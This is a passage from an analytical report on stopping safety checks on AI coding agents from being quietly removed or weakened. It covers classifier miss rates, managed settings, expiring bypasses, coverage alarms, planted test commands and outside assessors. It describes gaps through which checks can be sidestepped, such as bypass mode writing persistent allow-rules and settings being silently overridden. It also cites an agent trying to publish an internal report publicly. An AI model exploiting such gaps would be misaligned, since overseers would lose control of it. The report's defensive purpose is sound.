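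A miss rate also needs a description of the test that produced it. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions Anthropic tested it on and 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, it missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it examined and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they chose cases close to the limit of what the user had allowed.

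Suppose a supplier offers the invented team a check with no delay and the same rate of false blocks. Switching would save the team about eight minutes a day. But if the new check misses 40% of harmful actions instead of 17%, the team would lose 11 minutes a day to the extra damage, leaving it about three minutes a day worse off than with the slower check.

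## Making the removal of agent checks visible and difficult

Making a check fast and accurate removes most of the reasons for switching it off, but people can still remove it by mistake. Knight Capital lost its share counter and Cloudflare lost its processor limit while engineers were working on something else, and neither company noticed until it had an accident. A company that runs AI agents also needs to make checks harder to remove and to find out quickly when one is gone.

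The evidence for the available measures is uneven. When American regulators made every broker run the same checks, economists could measure the effect on the market. Tests with planted dangerous commands have exposed weaknesses in one agent check, and its developer then reduced those weaknesses. The earlier cases mostly show what went wrong without separate control of the settings, bypasses that expire and alarms on coverage. They make these three measures plausible but don't show how well they would work for agents.

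### The same check for everyone

A developer whose agent never waits for permission finishes sooner than a colleague who reads every prompt, and a manager who compares their output will see only that the careful one is slower. The difference disappears if the company requires the same check in every session. Wedbush made this argument about stock orders in 2010, and Rule 15c3-5 put it into practice. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, took a step in this direction by making auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic.

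The stockbrokers' case is encouraging because naked access ended and trading became slightly cheaper. But a hedge fund could reach the exchange only through a member, whereas a developer who dislikes the company's agent can often use another one from a personal account. And a company cannot impose the check on anyone but its own staff, so its competitors may gain by letting their agents run unchecked.

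A mistake in a shared check also affects everyone who uses it. Suppose 1,000 developers at a company each run an agent that takes 400 checked actions a day. If an update raises the rate of false blocks from 0.4% to 1%, it adds 2,400 false blocks a day. Trying the update on 20 developers first would reveal the problem after about 50 extra blocks.

### Who controls the settings

Under Rule 15c3-5, the broker controls the limits because the client gains from loosening them. A developer waiting for a coding agent to finish likewise gains from loosening its checks, so a security team is a better choice to control the settings.

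Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains how an administrator can do this in Claude Code. The administrator writes a short file of rules and installs it on every developer's machine. The documentation's sample file stops the agent from reading files that typically hold passwords, turns off bypass mode, and makes Claude Code ignore any permission rules developers have written themselves. Developers' own settings cannot override the file, except in a few cases where a developer's stricter setting still counts. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes how administrators can also set the rules centrally in a web console.

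The agent should also be unable to change the settings. According to Anthropic, bypass mode skips the prompts even for changes to the project's settings folder. An agent in that mode could therefore add an allow-rule that remains after the session ends. The administrator's file is in a system folder that ordinary accounts normally can't change, but an agent running with administrator rights could change it.

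Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An administrator who relies on auto mode needs to restrict the other modes too.

Managed settings can also fail unnoticed. When a company delivers rules by more than one route, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any rule and ignores nearly everything in the others. For example, if the security team installs a strict file on every machine and a colleague later uses the web console to choose everyone's model, most of the strict file stops applying because the console ranks higher. Anthropic says Claude Code shows no warning when this happens, although a status command lists the skipped sources. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead.

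Coverage also varies with where the agent runs. Sessions on Anthropic's servers don't read the file on the developer's machine, and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, never fetch the rules from the web console. The console's rules also don't apply when a developer connects Claude Code to a different provider's servers. An administrator who sees the right rules on one laptop therefore can't assume they apply in these other cases.

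A security team may set limits that are too strict, because it is responsible for accidents but, unlike developers, isn't delayed by blocked commands. At Garner, teams working on the company's core intellectual property learned to adjust how permissive the classifier was for their own work, according to Vorwerck. This reduces false blocks but returns some control to the people who benefit from speed. The SEC's compromise for brokers would fit here. Developers could add limits, but only the security team could loosen them. Engineers already add limits voluntarily. Garner's platform manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and engineers at Nuro forbid commands that delete whole folders.

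### Bypasses that expire

Some bypasses are necessary, but they stay in place after the need has passed, as Citigroup's wider price threshold and most of the German factory bypasses did. IEC 61511, the standard for chemical plants, deals with this by requiring a time limit and substitute protection.

A bypass of an agent check could be an entry that lists the commands it allows, the person responsible, the reason, the substitute safeguard and the end time. The software would restore the check automatically at that time. For example, a developer moving a database might switch off the check for two hours while the agent uses an account that can't delete the backups.

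Expiry dates keep bypasses from piling up. If 50 developers each save one allow-rule a week and the rules never expire, the company has 2,600 after a year. If each rule lasts two weeks, only about 100 are in force at any time, few enough for one person to review.

The benefit depends on when people use the bypass. Auto mode's classifier misses 17% of harmful actions. If developers turn the classifier off for a random 5% of the agent's work, the share missed rises only to about 21% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.17). But they are most likely to turn it off for difficult work on live systems. If half of all harmful actions occur during the bypass, the share missed rises to 58.5%. In that case, the substitute safeguard matters more than the time limit.

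Developers who have to renew 30 expiring rules every fortnight will probably renew them all without reading them, as they already do with permission prompts. A rule that allows only the project's tests could reasonably be permanent, with expiry dates only for rules that allow risky commands. A bypass could also expire halfway through a database migration, so the software should warn the bypass's owner beforehand and let the current command finish.

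None of the earlier cases included an experiment comparing bypasses that expire with ones that don't. But expiry is a simple mechanism, and it addresses the inertia that kept Java tests switched off for years.

### Measuring coverage

To measure a check's coverage, a company needs to compare the number of agent actions that should have gone through the check with the number of decisions the check made. If the agent's tools ran 400 commands that a classifier should have checked, and the classifier recorded 388 decisions, coverage was 97%. The two counts need to come from different places because the check's own log doesn't record the commands that bypassed it.

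Companies may not have a complete record of what their agents do. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise*, a consultancy's guide, warns that Anthropic's interface for compliance records does not include every command Claude Code runs or every local file it opens. The guide recommends combining those records with Claude Code's own activity data and with device and network logs. Garner's platform manager told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without such data "would be very dangerous".

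An alarm can detect a fairly small drop in the share of commands the classifier checks. Suppose the company lets commands through unchecked when the classifier doesn't answer in time, and this normally happens to 0.1% of 400 commands a day, or one every two or three days. An engineer shortens the time limit, and the unchecked share rises to 3%, or 12 a day. An alarm that sounds at five unchecked commands in a day would be about 99% likely to detect the change on the first day. If timeouts were independent, it would give a false alarm less than once in 40 years. Real timeouts cluster when a server is overloaded, so the alarm would sound more often, but the company would want to know about those days too.

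In a review published in October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since widened that coverage.

If a team declares more kinds of command harmless and exempts them, protection falls but coverage can stay at 100%, because coverage includes only the commands the classifier is supposed to check. The company should therefore also track the share of all actions that are exempt. Neither figure will show whether someone has loosened the classifier's limits.

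### Planted test actions

A company can detect when a check's limits have been loosened by regularly sending it a dangerous command that it should stop, set up to do no harm if it gets through. If the check normally catches 90% of such commands, it will miss three in a row by chance once in 1,000 (0.1³). A team that sends one test command a day and sounds an alarm after three misses in a row would have a false alarm about every three years. If someone switches the check off, the alarm sounds on the third day. Without these tests, the hypothetical programming team, whose agent does harm about once every 50 days, would probably not notice for weeks.

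The number of consecutive misses needed to make chance an unlikely explanation depends on how often the check works. Auto mode's classifier catches 83% of real cases, so a check like it would miss three in a row by chance about once in 200 times. The team would need four misses in a row to bring that probability below one in 1,000.

Three misses in a row are good evidence that a check is off, but a poor way to detect one that has weakened. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, the check will miss all of the next three commands it should block only 6% of the time. A monthly batch of 50 such commands detects the decline more reliably. A check that still catches 90% will miss 12 or more in about one batch in 300, while a check that catches 60% will do so in more than 99% of batches.

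There is some evidence that planting commands works. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed how rarely people stop a dangerous command, and Apollo Research's two weeks of synthetic attacks led to a better classifier. But both were one-off evaluations, and neither shows that a company could plant commands every day without problems.

Another test that Anthropic commissioned shows why the planted command has to reach the check. Trajectory Labs hid instructions in material that agents would read, using 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attacks. The models almost never tried to carry out the attack, so the test revealed little about whether the check would have stopped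 them. A company should test the check by feeding it the dangerous command directly.

The test command should also take the same route as a real one. If it goes straight to the classifier, the test will pass even when a broad allow-rule lets real commands bypass the classifier. The team can instead send a real deletion command through the whole system, aimed at a worthless database created for the test. It has to be sure that the database is worthless, and it should vary the commands, because a classifier tuned to recognise last month's tests may be no better at catching new dangerous commands.

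### When the check itself fails

A company also has to decide whether to fail open or closed when the classifier is slow or broken. Cloudflare's engineers now make this choice separately for each component. For agents, it makes sense to choose separately for each action, based on how much of the damage a later review could undo.

In the invented team's figures, the check prevents an average loss of 2.4 seconds per action (0.83 × 40 hours ÷ 50,000). If the classifier is down and the agent has to wait a minute for each action, failing closed loses far more time than it saves. Waiting is even harder to justify for an edit to a file with a saved history. But if one in 500 changes to the live database is harmful and can't be undone, the check prevents an average loss of about four minutes per change, so waiting a minute is clearly worthwhile.

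Checks on sending information outside the company should nearly always fail closed. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. If the classifier had been unavailable and the system had been set to fail open, no later review could have made the report private again. An attacker might also overload the check, much as attackers could block Chrome's requests to find out whether a certificate had been revoked. Harmful actions would then be much more common than one in 50,000.

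There are options between failing open and failing closed. The system can ask a person, as auto mode does after three blocks in a row, if somebody is there to answer. For an agent that works overnight, waiting until morning may do very little harm. A program can also continue with the last rules that worked. Claude Code keeps a local copy of its centrally managed settings and applies it at start-up, so a brief network failure doesn't leave the agent without rules.

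### Outside assessors

A company's own security team depends on the company, and its managers may be under the same pressure as everyone else. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

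The earlier terms were much weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. Unlike someone with access to the logs, a reviewer with only a report can't discover that somebody has switched off a check the report describes as running.

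Readers outside Anthropic still have to take much of the result on trust. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

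OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether models undermine the controls on them during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

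These assessors have less freedom to talk to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

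The restriction matters for quietly removed checks because the first sign of one may well be a message in which one engineer tells another that the monitor was slow and is off for now. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

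Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors should examine more than the model, because many risks depend as much on the surrounding controls. One example is whether a company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, which an assessor could check by comparing the two counts described above. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitoring, which would give some idea of whether the improvements have lasted.

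These programmes are voluntary, and the companies help pay for some of the work, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding it.

### What the state laws require

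Three American states have laws on how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risk. One of them, California's SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

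New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes the same 30-day duty, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also includes it, in the version the state's Senate passed.

Whether any of this applies to a single check on an agent's commands depends mainly on the wording of the developer's framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a classifier will examine every command its internal agents issue. If it later wanted the classifier to examine only a tenth of them, it would have to change the framework to avoid breaking the promise, and it would then probably have to publish the change and its reasons. If the developer had written only that it "monitors internal agents", it could make the same cut without changing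 the text. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the California law doesn't define a material modification, so a developer could also argue that a change is too small to publish.

The laws are also aimed at catastrophic risks, which the Illinois bill defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Such laws plainly cover a classifier that blocks instructions for biological weapons, but probably not one that stops Claude Code from deleting a customer's branches. The duties fall on the developer, so they don't stop a customer from turning on bypass mode for its staff.

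The California requirements apply more clearly to checks on the developer's own agents. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. A summary could mention a weakened monitor if the people writing it know about the change.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring an annual independent audit from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the Senate's version, the auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and must have no financial interest in the company. California's bill also had an audit requirement until legislators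 removed it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### Workarounds, emergencies and paperwork

These measures all make checks more rigid, which can drive people to worse workarounds. Operators at Bayer's pesticide plant bypassed an interlock because a heater was inadequate, and a password on the bypass switch would not have fixed the heater. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards skipping checks altogether before Gusto adopted auto mode. If an administrator had disabled bypass mode but left the prompts unchanged, some of those engineers would probably have switched to another tool.

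A company should therefore find out which tasks the check obstructs, as in the incentive assessment for machine guards, and reduce those false blocks before it locks the settings. Very few components stayed opted out of Google's low-overhead bounds checks, which supports this approach.

Emergencies are a better reason to keep an override. If a website is down at three in the morning and the classifier blocks the command that would repair it, waiting for the security team could be worse than the risk of running it. But the engineer doesn't need to turn off the agent's checks. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take one has to switch modes or run the command by hand. Running it by hand leaves the check in place for everything the agent does next.

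An emergency route needs its own limits. Cloudflare's engineers had a fast route for firewall rules and ended up using it for routine changes too. A company could count how often people use the route and require a second person to confirm each use. That confirmation might have made Goldman's employee hesitate before lifting the circuit breakers. The route must also work when other systems don't, unlike the control panel that Cloudflare's engineers couldn't get into during the 2019 outage.

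Certification can easily turn into paperwork. Knight's review of its controls mostly listed the checks the company already had, and an audit of an AI developer could have the same problem if the auditor only compares one document with another.

A more useful certificate would contain the measured coverage, the results of the planted commands, and every open bypass with its owner and end date. The auditor could then repeat part of the test, for example by choosing ten new commands from the same range of difficulty. If the check really caught 90% of such commands, as the company claimed, it would stop five or fewer of the ten in only about one audit in 600.
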